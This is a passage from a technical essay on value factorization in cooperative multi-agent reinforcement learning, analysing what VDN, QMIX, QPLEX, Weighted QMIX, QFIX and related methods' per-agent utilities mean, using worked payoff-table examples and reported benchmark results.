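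The formula rests on two assumptions. The agents that produced the data must have chosen their actions independently of one another, giving every action some chance. Also, each agent's own observation must be enough to identify the state. In the simplest case, where every agent sees the state directly, the solution is

$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[y \mid s, a_i\bigr] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[y \mid s\bigr] + w_i(s), \qquad \sum_i w_i(s) = 0.$$

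The first term is the average target over the records in which agent $i$ took action $a_i$, whatever its teammates did. The formula then subtracts most of the overall average from this term. The last term, $w_i(s)$, is an arbitrary offset.

Wang and colleagues prove the general version with a matrix pseudo-inverse, but the simple case needs only a few lines. Fix the state and leave it out of the notation. At the best fit, the errors over all records with a given $a_i$ must average to zero, because otherwise we could reduce the squared error by shifting $Q_i(a_i)$. The teammates chose independently of $a_i$, so their utilities have the same average in those records as in all the others. Writing $\bar Q_j$ for agent $j$'s average utility in the data, the condition is

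$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid a_i] = Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} \bar Q_j.$$

Averaging over $a_i$ as well gives $\sum_j \bar Q_j = \mathbb{E}[y]$, so the agents' average utilities must add up to the average target. No other condition determines how to divide it among them. If every agent gets an equal share, $\mathbb{E}[y]/n$, then agent $i$'s teammates together have $\frac{n-1}{n}\mathbb{E}[y]$, which is the amount the formula subtracts. The offset $w_i$ is agent $i$'s average utility minus an equal share.

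Wang and colleagues read the formula as counterfactual credit. On their reading, the first term evaluates the agent's action, and the subtracted average is a baseline for what the team could expect if the agent chose as it usually does in the data. They also defend weighting this average by $(n-1)/n$, whereas other counterfactual methods subtract all of it. If every joint action gives a reward of 1, their formula gives each agent $1/n$, so the credits add up to the reward. COMA, a policy-gradient method that subtracts the full average, would give every agent 0.

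The reading is sound for the part of the utility that varies with the agent's action, but the weight can't bear much interpretation. An equal split is only one of the solutions, and $w_i$ can turn it into any other. What every solution has in common is

$$Q_i(a_i) - \bar Q_i = \mathbb{E}[y \mid a_i] - \mathbb{E}[y],$$

the change in the average target when agent $i$ commits to $a_i$ and its teammates behave as they did in the data. In tasks with more than one step, $y$ is itself partly a prediction, since it includes the maximum of the current $Q_{tot}$. Even this difference is then a difference in returns only to the extent that $Q_{tot}$ is right.

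### The formula on the two-agent game

In the one-step game, $y$ is the payoff. If both agents choose between A and B with equal probability, the payoff averages 0.5 when a given agent plays A, 4.5 when it plays B, and 2.5 overall. With no offset, subtracting half the overall average gives utilities of $0.5 - 1.25 = -0.75$ for A and $4.5 - 1.25 = 3.25$ for B. The table compares this case with data from agents that each play B nine times in ten.

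| | Both flip coins | Both play B nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff after A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average payoff after B | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Average payoff overall | 2.5 | 6.66 |
| Utility of A | −0.75 | −2.43 |
| Utility of B | 3.25 | 3.97 |
| $Q_{tot}(A,A)$, true payoff 0 | −1.5 | −4.86 |
| $Q_{tot}(A,B)$ and $Q_{tot}(B,A)$, true payoff 1 | 2.5 | 1.54 |
| $Q_{tot}(B,B)$, true payoff 8 | 6.5 | 7.94 |

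Real networks come close to the coin-flip column. Rashid and colleagues trained VDN for 5,000 episodes of fully random play on a two-step task that contains this game. VDN learned values of −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51 for the four joint actions, while the formula gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. Part of the gap between the learned values and the true payoffs is unavoidable, because no sum of utilities can match a table in which 0 + 8 differs from 1 + 1.

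The utility of A is −0.75, which cannot be an expected return because no payoff in this game is negative. When an agent plays A, the team earns either 0 or 1, so the expected return of A is between 0 and 1 whatever the teammate does.

An offset can turn one agent's utilities into expected returns. Adding 1.25 to agent 1's utilities makes them 0.5 and 4.5, the values that independent Q-learning would find with a coin-flipping teammate, but agent 2's utilities then have to fall by 1.25, to −2 and 2. Ordinary training can produce this offset by accident. Each update adds the same amount to one utility of each agent, so the difference between the agents' totals never changes. If agent 1's utility for B starts at 5 and the other three start at 0, that difference is 5, and training on coin-flip data leads to 0.5 and 4.5 for agent 1 and to −2 and 2 for agent 2. Someone who inspected only agent 1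 would find two correct expected returns, but the offset that makes them correct came from the initial values, not the data.

The two agents' utilities can't both be expected returns. If a teammate plays B with probability $p$, the expected returns are $p$ for A and $1 + 7p$ for B, a gap of $1 + 6p$. On coin-flip data, every solution has a gap of 4 between the utilities of A and B, so they can match expected returns only if $p = 0.5$, which gives 0.5 and 4.5. Both agents would need an offset of +1.25 to reach these values, but the offsets must add up to zero.

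The second column of the table shows how much the utilities depend on the behaviour data. When teammates play B more often, A's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but its utility falls from −0.75 to −2.43. This happens because the overall average rises by 4.16, and half of that increase is subtracted from every utility, which outweighs A's gain of 0.4. So a falling utility doesn't necessarily mean that an action has become worse for the team. The action may have improved, but by less than the team's average did.

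Independent Q-learning's values also depend on teammates' behaviour, but its 4.5 for B is still the team's expected return when the teammate chooses by coin flip. With VDN, a change in the teammate's behaviour alters both the expected return and the agent's share of the total, and nobody can separate the two effects from one agent's utilities alone. Wang and colleagues also show that on some data the fit never converges and the summed utilities grow without limit.

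The first assumption, that agents chose independently, affects the utilities. Suppose the agents usually match, with (A,A) and (B,B) making up 40% of the records each and the mixed pairs 10% each. The payoff then averages 0.2 after A, 6.6 after B and 3.4 overall, so the formula would give utilities of −1.5 and 4.9. The actual least-squares fit, with no offset, gives −0.3 and 3.7. The average payoff after B is high partly because the teammate usually played B as well, and the regression assigns that part to the teammate.

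Real training data often break the independence assumption, even when the agents explore independently. A memory that mixes old and new episodes contains actions from several policies. Suppose half the records come from agents that choose by coin flip and half from agents that play B 95% of the time. Each agent then plays B in 72.5% of the records. If their choices were independent across the whole memory, both would play B in 52.6% of the records, but they actually do so in 57.6%. The datasets in Wang and colleagues' own StarCraft experiments are mixed in this way, because they contain everything recorded while a VDN team was learning.

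The formula probably can't be extended much. Wang and colleagues prove that a version that dropped either assumption would also solve any least-squares problem with a matrix of zeros and ones. They know of no analytical solution to that general problem. For the assumption about observations, they construct a task in which each agent sees one bit of the state and has only one action, so the utilities are regression coefficients. Whether or not the assumptions hold, the utilities can't be read as expected returns, because the sum alone makes offsets possible.

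### Rewards read off after training

There is a good objection to all this. A value function needs a reward, but why must the environment supply it? Given any utilities, we can run the Bellman equation backwards and define the reward that would make them correct:

$$\rho_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = Q_i(h_i,a_i) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{b} Q_i(h_i',b) \mid \mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}\bigr].$$

By construction, $Q_i$ satisfies a Bellman equation with $\rho_i$ as the reward. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the utilities are bounded, that equation has only one solution. So $Q_i$ is a value function in the sense that it equals the expected discounted sum of $\rho_i$ when every agent takes its highest-utility action from the next step on.

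The objection gets better when $Q_{tot}$ is an exact sum. Adding up the implied rewards gives

$$\sum_i \rho_i = Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{a}')\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}],$$

because the maximum of a sum of separate utilities is the sum of their maxima, and because $Q_{tot}$ satisfies the team's own Bellman equation. The implied rewards therefore divide the real reward among the agents with nothing left over. It would be natural to conclude that VDN has discovered each agent's individual reward.

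An offset spoils the conclusion. Adding $w_i(s)$ to agent $i$'s utilities changes its implied reward by

$$w_i(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[w_i(s') \mid s,\mathbf{a}\bigr].$$

This has the form of potential-based reward shaping, a standard way of adding rewards without changing which policies are best. Sunehag and colleagues mention the 1999 result behind it when they explain why individual rewards are hard to design by hand: only a small class of added rewards is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. Offsets belong to that class, so they preserve the agents' choices even though they change how the reward is divided among the agents.

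If the 8 in the payoff table is changed to a 2, each B adds 1 and $Q_{tot}$ is exact. When the team plays this game repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.9, one correct solution gives both agents utilities of 9 for A and 10 for B. The implied rewards are then $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ for A and 1 for B, which match what each action adds to the payoff. Moving 5 from each of agent 2's utilities to agent 1's gives another correct solution.

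| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Implied reward for A | Implied reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, no offset | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1, offset +5 | 14 | 15 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent 2, offset −5 | 4 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The implied rewards still add up to 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four joint actions. Agent 1 now seems to earn half a point more per round than before, and agent 2 half a point less, although neither behaves differently. A shift of 5 required the same half-point change in the grid world, but the shifted numbers were wrong there because the environment had fixed the rewards. In this case the rewards are derived from the utilities, so they change along with them.

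Per-agent functions can also be expected returns without showing what each agent contributed. *Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2022) defines a partial Q-function for each agent from any set of individual rewards that add up to the team's reward, and the partial functions then add up to the joint action-value. The paper notes that such a split always exists, because agent 1 can have the whole reward and everyone else zero. Agent 1's partial function is then the full joint action-value, and the others' are zero everywhere, regardless of which agents contributed to the reward.

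Utilities are more restricted than this, since each depends only on its own agent's information and action. That is why an exact sum leaves only offsets free. However, we still can't use the implied reward to test the utility it came from. Each of the robot's 795 learned predictions could be wrong, because the researchers had chosen the sensor, the policy and the discount factor before the robot made any prediction. But we choose the reward $\rho_i$ afterwards to make the prediction right, and we could do that for any numbers.

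When $Q_{tot}$ is not exact, the implied rewards do not even add up to the team's reward. Our original game has one step, so the implied rewards are the utilities themselves, which are −0.75 and 3.25 on coin-flip data. Their sums for the four joint actions are −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, which are not the payoffs of the game.

### When a per-agent value is a return

A per-agent utility is not an expected return because no reward has been fixed in advance for each agent. For example, two agents might work on separate tasks, where neither can affect the other, and earn rewards of 2 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2 when each acts well. The expected returns of 2 and 6 are one correct solution for VDN, but if it receives only the shared reward of 8, it is as likely to learn 4 and 4. If the training algorithm receives the two rewards separately, the ambiguity disappears because each agent's function has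 its own target. Sunehag and colleagues contrast VDN with a 2003 method that works this way, adding up Q-functions that agents have learned from individual rewards.

Zohar and colleagues' deep-learning version, LOMAQ, divides the agents into groups and trains one function per group on its members' rewards. If each group contains only one agent, each function estimates the expected return for that agent's reward. Each agent still chooses its actions using a separate utility, and monotonic networks compute the group functions from these utilities. Only the networks' outputs can be read as expected returns, and the utilities can still be rescaled as before.

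Most teams are not made up of agents on separate tasks. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose agents affect one another along the edges of a known graph. The team's reward is the average of local rewards, one per agent, and each local reward depends only on nearby agents. The paper's firefighting task shows how a designer might define these local rewards. Fires spread between homes, firefighters choose which home to visit, and each home's fire level is a penalty split equally among the firefighters who can reach it. A home at level 3 with two firefighters in reach adds −1.5 to the local reward of each.

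An agent's influence travels at most one edge per step. Rashwan and colleagues define an agent's local value as the expected discounted sum of the rewards it could have influenced by the time they arrive. These include its neighbours' rewards at first, then those of agents two edges away, and so on. If the other agents keep their policies fixed, the rest of the team's return doesn't depend on this agent's policy, so improving its local value improves the team's value by the same amount. The local value is an expected return for a single agent, and anyone with the graph and the local rewards could check it by running the policy and adding up the discounted rewards.

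Local values don't divide the team's value among the agents, however, because several agents may influence the same reward. If every agent neighbours every other, each local value is the whole team's return. On large graphs, the sums also include increasingly distant agents and can become very large and noisy.

Rashwan and colleagues therefore propose a second definition, the diffusion value function, which does divide the total. Each local reward is split equally among the agents with an edge leading to the agent that receives it, and the split is repeated once for every step that passes before the reward arrives. With three agents in a row, each connected to itself and its neighbours, an immediate reward of 1 at agent 1 goes half to agent 1 and half to agent 2. If the same reward arrives one step later, each half is split again. Before discounting, agents 1 and 2 then get five twelfths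 each and agent 3 gets one sixth, because agent 3 has had time to affect the reward through agent 2.

With this rule, the agents' values have their own Bellman equation with a single solution, and their average is the team's value. Adding an offset to the values would break the equation. The equal split is still a choice, and Rashwan and colleagues call the function a surrogate, but they made the choice before training and stated it. They also distinguish the function from VDN and QMIX, which factorize the network that estimates one global value and don't define a value for each agent. In their experiments, learning from diffusion values raised the average reward by up to 11% over methods that used global or local values.

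This approach requires a known, fixed graph and a reward that decomposes along it. Zohar and colleagues avoid the need for given local rewards by training a network for each agent's reward so that the outputs add up to the shared one. The loss again compares only a total with the team's reward, so adding 1 to one agent's learned reward and subtracting 1 from another's leaves the fit unchanged.

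## When the utilities mislead learning, and the richer mixers that respond

Offsets are harmless to the team because they cancel in $Q_{tot}$. Errors in $Q_{tot}$ are more serious because the training target, $r + \gamma \max Q_{tot}$, includes the highest value at the next step. An error in that value also distorts the value at the step before and can change which action looks best.

### A safe 7 or a possible 8

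The two-step game on which Rashid and colleagues trained VDN shows this. At the first step, agent 1 decides which game the team plays next, and agent 2's action has no effect. If agent 1 plays A, the next game pays 7 whatever the agents do. If it plays B, they play the running example, with payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8. The best plan therefore earns 8. After fully random play, VDN and QMIX had learned these values:

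| Highest $Q_{tot}$ | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| In the safe game (true value 7) | 7.02 | 7.00 |
| In the running game (true value 8) | 6.51 | 8.00 |
| At the first step, if agent 1 plays A | 6.94 | 6.93 |
| At the first step, if agent 1 plays B | 6.36 | 7.92 |

VDN estimates a lower value for the running game than for the safe one, so agent 1 plays A and the team gets 7, whereas with QMIX agent 1 plays B and the team gets 8. VDN's utilities still lead to the right actions within the running game, since both agents' utilities rank B above A there. But their sum underestimates the value of (B,B), which matters only when the team has to compare that game with another.

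How far too low depends on the behaviour data. If each agent independently plays B with probability $p$ in the running game, the least-squares solution for a sum gives

$$Q_{tot}(B,B) = 8 - 6(1-p)^2.$$

The 6 is $0 + 8 - 1 - 1$, which measures how far the payoffs are from being a sum of per-agent terms. The estimate is 6.5 when the agents choose by coin flip and passes 7 once $p$ exceeds about 0.59, so a VDN team that mostly took its highest-utility actions would probably have found the better branch. Rashid and colleagues used random play so that both methods would see every joint action and differ only in the mixer. They also trained both methods on random one-step games with two to four agents and a highest payoff of 10, and QMIX estimated that maximum much more accurately.

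### Summed utilities that grow without limit

In the two-step game, the error propagates back only one step. If the team can return to the same state, the error can feed into its own target and grow. Wang and colleagues construct a task with two agents and two states where this happens. In the first state, the team earns a reward of 1 if both agents play B and 0 otherwise. It stays in that state unless both play A, which moves it permanently to a second state with no reward. The best policy is to always play B, which gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

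Let $V$ be the current estimate of the highest $Q_{tot}$ in the first state. The next round's targets are $1 + \gamma V$ for (B,B), $\gamma V$ for the two mixed pairs and 0 for (A,A). They depart from a sum by $(1 + \gamma V) + 0 - 2\gamma V = 1 - \gamma V$. On data from uniformly random play, the fit at (B,B) misses its target by a quarter of this, just as it missed 8 by a quarter of 6. The new estimate is

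$$V_{\text{new}} = 1 + \gamma V - \tfrac14(1 - \gamma V) = \tfrac34 + \tfrac54\,\gamma V.$$

If $\gamma$ is above 4/5, the factor in front of $V$ is greater than 1 and the estimate grows without limit. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start at 0, the estimate rises to 0.75, 1.59 and 2.54 in the first three rounds, passes the true value of 10 in the ninth, and reaches about 2,160 after fifty. The estimate can still be wrong with a smaller discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.7$, it settles at 6, although the true value is 3.3. Wang and colleagues prove that the values diverge from every starting point for $\gamma$ between 4/5 and 1. When they trained VDN with neural networks on the task, its values also diverged.

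The agents would still play B in this task, because each agent's utility for B stays above its utility for A as both the estimate and the gap grow. In a larger task, though, the inflated value could lead the team towards this state from other states where it had better options.

Data closer to the team's own policy fixes the problem here. If each agent plays B with probability $p$, the factor becomes $\gamma\,(1 + (1-p)^2)$. Agents that prefer B and choose at random one time in ten play A 5% of the time, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is about 0.902 and the estimate settles at 10.2. Wang and colleagues' simulations were also stable when the share of random actions was 0.1 or 0.01. Wang and colleagues also prove a more general result for agents that keep collecting new data with their current utilities: if the share of random actions is small enough, at least one set of utilities that produces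 the best policy stays the same from round to round. This guarantee is local, so a team that starts far from such utilities may never reach them.

The guarantee is stronger for a mixer that can represent every function satisfying IGM. Its values converge to those of the best policy from any starting point, on any data that gives every joint action some chance. The mixer can match any table of targets exactly, so each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, as in Q-learning for one agent. The proof assumes that each agent's observation identifies the state and that every round finds the best possible fit, which gradient descent on a neural network may not do.

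Wang and colleagues tested the difference on nine StarCraft maps. On each map, they trained new teams only on data recorded while a VDN team was learning. QPLEX and QTRAN, two methods meant to cover the full IGM class, performed best. VDN did poorly, even though a VDN team had produced the data. The researchers added the full state to every agent's observations to satisfy the theory's assumption, so the experiment is weaker evidence about agents with a limited view.

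### Payoffs that no monotonic mixer can match

QMIX reproduces the running game because B is each agent's better action whatever its teammate does. If the payoff for (A,A) changes from 0 to 2, QMIX can no longer reproduce the game. An agent should now play A when its teammate plays A, for 2 instead of 1, but should still play B when its teammate plays B. Each agent's utilities give only one ranking of its actions, which can't change with the teammate's action. If agent 1's utility is higher for B, a monotonic mixer must give (B,A) at least as high a value as (A,A), although their payoffs are 1 and 2. If the utility is higher for A, the mixer must give (A,B) at least as high a value as (B,B), although their payoffs are 1 and 8.

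The closest monotonic fit, with equal weight on all four joint actions, gives 4/3 to each of the three poor ones and 8 to (B,B). The team still makes the right choice, and the value in the training target is correct.

With more actions, the fit can also lead agents to choose the wrong actions. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game from Son and colleagues in which two agents each have three actions. The team earns 8 if both play C, loses 12 if only one does, and earns nothing if neither does. According to the paper, the best monotonic fit gives (C,C) a value of −12 and matches the other eight payoffs, so the agents avoid C.

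That fit has a single error of 20, so its squared error is 400. A better monotonic fit gives (C,C) its true value of 8 and every other joint action −6. It has eight errors of 6, and their squares add up to 288. An ideal QMIX would therefore choose (C,C), the best joint action, though gradient descent might still stop at a worse fit.

The failure does occur if we lower the 8 to 6. The fit with the right choice still has an error of 288, but a fit with 0 where neither agent plays C and −8.4 everywhere else has an error of about 259, so the agents learn to avoid C and earn 0. They miss the best joint action because it is only one of nine entries, and the least-squares fit has a lower total error when it is less accurate there and more accurate on the rest.

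### Changing what the fit has to get right

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer but gives some errors less weight. One version gives full weight to the best joint action and a smaller weight $\alpha$ to all others. The other gives full weight to any joint action whose $Q_{tot}$ is below its target, since that action may be better than currently estimated. In the game just described, the first version with $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers the right fit's error from 288 to 144 and the wrong fit's from 259 to 216, so the right fit now has the lower error. Rashid and colleagues prove that a small enough $\alpha$ recovers the best joint action under both weightings when agents see the full state.

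The method needs a second network, which estimates the joint action-value without a monotonicity constraint, because nobody knows in advance which joint action is best and $Q_{tot}$ is now deliberately inaccurate for poor actions. Searching this network for the best joint action would take too long, so the method selects each agent's highest-utility action and uses the second network's value for that joint action in the target.

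In a predator-prey task with eight agents, the team lost 2 points whenever an agent tried to catch prey alone. QMIX never reached a positive score, but both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task. Both versions also outperformed the other methods on two easier StarCraft maps when the agents explored for longer than usual. On the harder corridor map, however, only plain QMIX with extra exploration won any battles. Changing the design of the second network considerably improved Weighted QMIX's results on corridor, so the weighting was not the only cause of its failure there.

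QTRAN also learns an unrestricted joint value, but pairs it with a plain sum of utilities. The sum must equal the unrestricted value at the joint action the agents would choose, and must not fall below it anywhere else. For payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 8, utilities of 1 for A and 4 for B meet both conditions. The sums are 2, 5, 5 and 8, which are far too high when the agents choose different actions but still highest at the best joint action. A utility of 3 for A would also meet the conditions. Enforcing them exactly for every joint action would take too much computation, so QTRAN uses penalties that only encourage them.

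The evidence on QTRAN is mixed. Rashid and colleagues found that it barely beat independent Q-learning on fairly easy StarCraft maps. It solved the predator-prey task, but more slowly than Weighted QMIX. On Wang and colleagues' recorded data, it was among the best methods.

### Mixers for the full IGM class

QPLEX enlarges the set of functions the mixer can represent by multiplying each agent's advantage by a positive weight that can depend on the whole joint action. With suitable weights, (A,A) can be worth more than the mixed pairs even though both agents rank B above A, so QPLEX can match payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 8 exactly, which no monotonic mixer can do. But a mixer doesn't necessarily learn a solution it can represent. Rashid and colleagues found that QPLEX also failed at predator-prey.

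In the QPLEX theory, the weights depend on the agents' joint history, but the usual implementations calculate them from the state instead. *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues, 2025) shows that QPLEX still satisfies IGM after this substitution but can no longer represent every function that does. The paper's own method, DuelMIX, includes the joint history in the mixer's input again. Its agents also have separate outputs for value and advantage, while QPLEX derives both from a single utility.

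The experiments compared the methods on a lighter version of the StarCraft testbed, with ten runs of each. They also replaced the state in the mixer with a constant that carries no information. The table gives the average returns on three maps.

| Map | QMIX | QPLEX | DuelMIX | DuelMIX with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 16.0 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 17.0 |
| 5s10z | 15.8 | 16.4 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
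| 7sz | 16.7 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 17.9 |

DuelMIX had the highest average on all three maps, and its results varied much less between runs than QPLEX's. But its lead of 1.2 on the first map is smaller than the ±2.7 margin around QPLEX's score. Replacing the state with a constant lowered DuelMIX's score slightly on two maps and not at all on the third. After Marchesini and colleagues tuned QPLEX, it scored 18.3 on 5s10z with a constant and 16.2 with the state. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come from tuning rather than from what the mixers can represent.

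Baisero and colleagues argue that most of QPLEX's machinery is unnecessary. Their method, QFIX, starts from a simpler factorization such as VDN or QMIX and adds a small correction. The version they use in experiments is

$$Q_{tot} = Q_{\text{simple}} + w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,A_{\text{simple}} + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad w(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) > -1.$$

Here $A_{\text{simple}}$ is the joint action's value minus the best joint action's value, both under the simple model. Suppose that model is VDN, with utilities of 3 for A and 4 for B, and the payoffs are 2 for (A,A), 1 for the mixed pairs and 8 for (B,B). The utilities sum to 6, 7 and 8 respectively, so $A_{\text{simple}}$ is −2, −1 and 0. With $b = 0$, adding $A_{\text{simple}}$ to these sums with a weight of 2 for (A,A) and 6 for the mixed pairs gives the exact payoffs.

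During training, the algorithm blocks gradients through $A_{\text{simple}}$ in the correction. With VDN as the simple model, each agent therefore receives the full joint error with a slope of 1, as in VDN, but the error is measured after the correction. Blocking the gradient improves performance considerably, though Baisero and colleagues say nobody fully understands why.

Baisero and colleagues tested three variants of QFIX on SMACv2, a newer version of the StarCraft testbed with randomly chosen unit types, with five runs per method in each of nine scenarios. The correction raised VDN and QMIX to about QPLEX's level, and training was more stable than with QPLEX. In 2025, they wrote that QFIX "performs better" than QPLEX, but in the 2026 version of the paper they describe the QFIX variants as only marginally ahead.

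The saving in size is clearer. For the largest Protoss battles, with twenty units on each side, QPLEX's mixer has 882,000 parameters, QMIX's has 201,000, and the VDN-based QFIX mixer has 138,000. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents, QMIX-based QFIX did best on the three harder kitchens, but that comparison did not include QPLEX. In the StarCraft experiments, both QFIX and QPLEX calculated their weights from the state alone, so neither covered the full IGM class. Those experiments are therefore better evidence that a small, flexible correction helps than that representing every IGM function does.

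### Getting stuck on a poor joint action

Even a good mixer learns from data that depend on what the team is already doing. Suppose two agents have settled on (A,A) in the game with payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 8, and each chooses at random 5% of the time. Each then plays B 2.5% of the time, so (B,B) comes up about once in 1,600 rounds. Under VDN, A remains the better action as long as the teammate plays B less than 12.5% of the time. QMIX switches to (B,B) once each agent plays B more than about 3.7% of the time, because its fit can give (B,B) a high value without raising the value of the mixed pairs. Both thresholds are above 2.5%, so an ideal fit with either method to the team's current data leaves the agents at (A,A), earning 2.

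*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls a joint action a stable point if agents that currently choose it would choose it again under the best fit. To find that fit, we set everything in the loss that depends on the current joint action, such as the exploration or the weights, and then minimize the loss. A method is guaranteed to end at the best joint action only if that action is stable under every best fit and no other joint action is stable.

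According to the paper, none of the main methods meets this condition. With QPLEX, the best joint action is stable, but some worse ones can be too. ResQ adds a non-positive correction to a monotonic mixer, and with it only the best joint action is stable. But several fits are equally good, and some of them lead the agents away from the best joint action even after they have found it.

With Weighted QMIX, the best joint action is sometimes not stable for any $\alpha$, which seems to contradict the proof that a small enough $\alpha$ always works. A two-agent game shows how both can be right:

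| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 6 | 7 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 8 |

Let (B,B) have a weight of 1 and every other joint action a weight of $\alpha$. If agent 1 ranks B higher, the fit must give (B,A) at least as high a value as (A,A). The error is smallest when both values are 3, and it is then $18\alpha$. If agent 1 ranks A higher, the fit only has to give (A,B) and (B,B) the same value, somewhere between 7 and 8, and the error is less than $\alpha$. The second fit therefore has the lower error however small $\alpha$ is. $Q_{tot}$ then has two highest entries, one of which is the best joint action, so the theorem holds in a weak sense. But agent 1 strictly prefers A, so the team earns 7.

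The paper's remedy is to factorize in several rounds, so that the team doesn't have to find the best joint action in a single round. After each round, the algorithm subtracts the payoff of the joint action just chosen from every payoff and sets negative results to zero. If the team chose (A,A) for a payoff of 2, the payoffs 2, 1, 1 and 8 become 0, 0, 0 and 6. B is now the better action for each agent if its teammate ever plays B, and a monotonic mixer can fit the new payoffs exactly. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on predator-prey and StarCraft tasks.

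### Better totals, but still no returns for single agents

All of these methods still train on the team's return and give no agent's utility a target of its own. In Weighted QMIX and QTRAN, the closest thing to an expected return is the output of the unrestricted network, which estimates the value of joint actions. The utilities are used only to select a joint action. In the QFIX example, agent 1's utility for A could be −96 instead of 3, and with different weights the model would still produce the same payoffs and choices.

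DuelMIX's separate level output looks the most like a single agent's state value, but the mixer can multiply it by a positive or negative weight because the level does not affect which action the agent chooses. The team's predicted return can therefore fall when one agent's level rises.

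## Whether utilities measure each agent's contribution

A trained team produces one utility per agent at every step, so anyone who wants to know which agents mattered is likely to look at these utilities first. In VDN they sum to the joint value, but a sum tells us much less about single agents than *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu et al., 2025) suggests when it describes VDN as "highly interpretable" for this reason.

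### What one agent's utilities can tell us

At a given history, an agent's utilities rank its own actions. When the utilities are combined by a plain sum, the gaps between an agent's utilities are meaningful too. For example, on coin-flip data from the running game, each agent's utility for B is 4 higher than its utility for A. But neither the ranking nor the gaps can be used to compare one agent with another.

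Suppose we add 10 to both of agent 1's utilities and subtract 10 from both of agent 2's:

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | $Q_{tot}(B,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | −0.75 | 3.25 | −0.75 | 3.25 | 6.5 |
| After the shift | 9.25 | 13.25 | −10.75 | −6.75 | 6.5 |

Like any offset, this leaves the loss and both agents' choices unchanged. But agent 1 now appears to help the team greatly and agent 2 appears to hurt it, even though the two are interchangeable in this game. We also can't compare an agent's utilities at different times, because the offset may differ between time steps. If an agent's utility drops from 5 to 2 during a battle, the team may be no worse off, because its teammates' utilities may have risen by a total of 3.

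In this example, an idle agent can be identified by its equal utilities across actions, but those utilities need not be near zero. When a third agent whose actions have no effect on the payoff joins the team, its utilities on coin-flip data with no offset are 0.83 for both actions, a third of the average payoff of 2.5. The two useful agents then each have utilities of −1.17 for A and 2.83 for B, so the idle agent scores higher than a useful agent that plays A.

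An agent can have equal utilities for all its actions and still affect the team's reward. Suppose the team earns 8 when two agents choose the same action and 0 when they don't. If both agents chose between their two actions by coin flip in the training data, each would get a utility of 2 for both actions. Their utilities would be equal across actions, like an idle agent's, even though either agent could reduce the team's reward from 8 to 0 by switching when they match. Utilities can also differ between actions that don't affect the reward, as with the useless button that an agent happened to press whenever its teammate did something useful.

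### The mixer's slope as credit

Some researchers measure credit from the mixer instead. *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's credit as the slope $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i$, which also determines how much of the team's error reaches that agent in training. The method computes this slope at every step and collects the values for a whole episode. By this measure, VDN gives all agents equal credit, while QMIX can give some agents more than others.

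Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested whether QMIX's slopes depend on which agent is which. They trained one team with QMIX, a second with a version of QMIX that shuffled the order of the utilities entering the mixer at every training epoch, and a third with their own method. They pooled ten episodes from each team, converted each mixer's slopes at every step into shares that add up to one, and measured how much the shares differed between mixers. On two StarCraft maps, QMIX's shares were similar to those of the shuffled version, which also performed about as well. They conclude that QMIX's credits are ambiguous.

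Their remedy gives each agent a learned vector and adds a loss term that is low when a linear classifier can identify an agent from its slopes in an episode. This raised QMIX's average win rate from 38% to 87% on the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z and from 58% to 80% on corridor, but lowered it slightly on 7sz, from 33% to 29%.

Making the slopes more distinct can help a team learn, but it doesn't make them a measure of contribution. The extra term favours any consistent difference between agents, even between two that do the same job equally well. The closest thing to a check is a small game called Turn, in which two agents take turns eating apples and a fence traps whichever one is waiting. QMIX sometimes gave the trapped agent the larger slope. With the extra term, the two slopes rose alternately as the agents took turns.

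The slope also depends on the arbitrary scale of the utilities. The earlier rescaling of the one-unit mixer multiplied agent 1's utilities by 10 without changing $Q_{tot}$, but it lowered that agent's slope at (B,B) from 1 to 0.1. With the softmax that Liu, Zhou and colleagues use to compute shares, agent 1's share falls from 50% to 29%.

Multiplying the mixer's slope by the gap between the agent's utilities for B and A partly fixes the problem. At (B,B), this gives 7 for agent 1 on either scale, which is also what the team would lose if agent 1 switched to A. At (A,A), however, the mixer is almost flat, so the product is only about 0.006, while a switch to B would add 1. Comparing the two joint values directly is more accurate, and this is the idea behind difference rewards.

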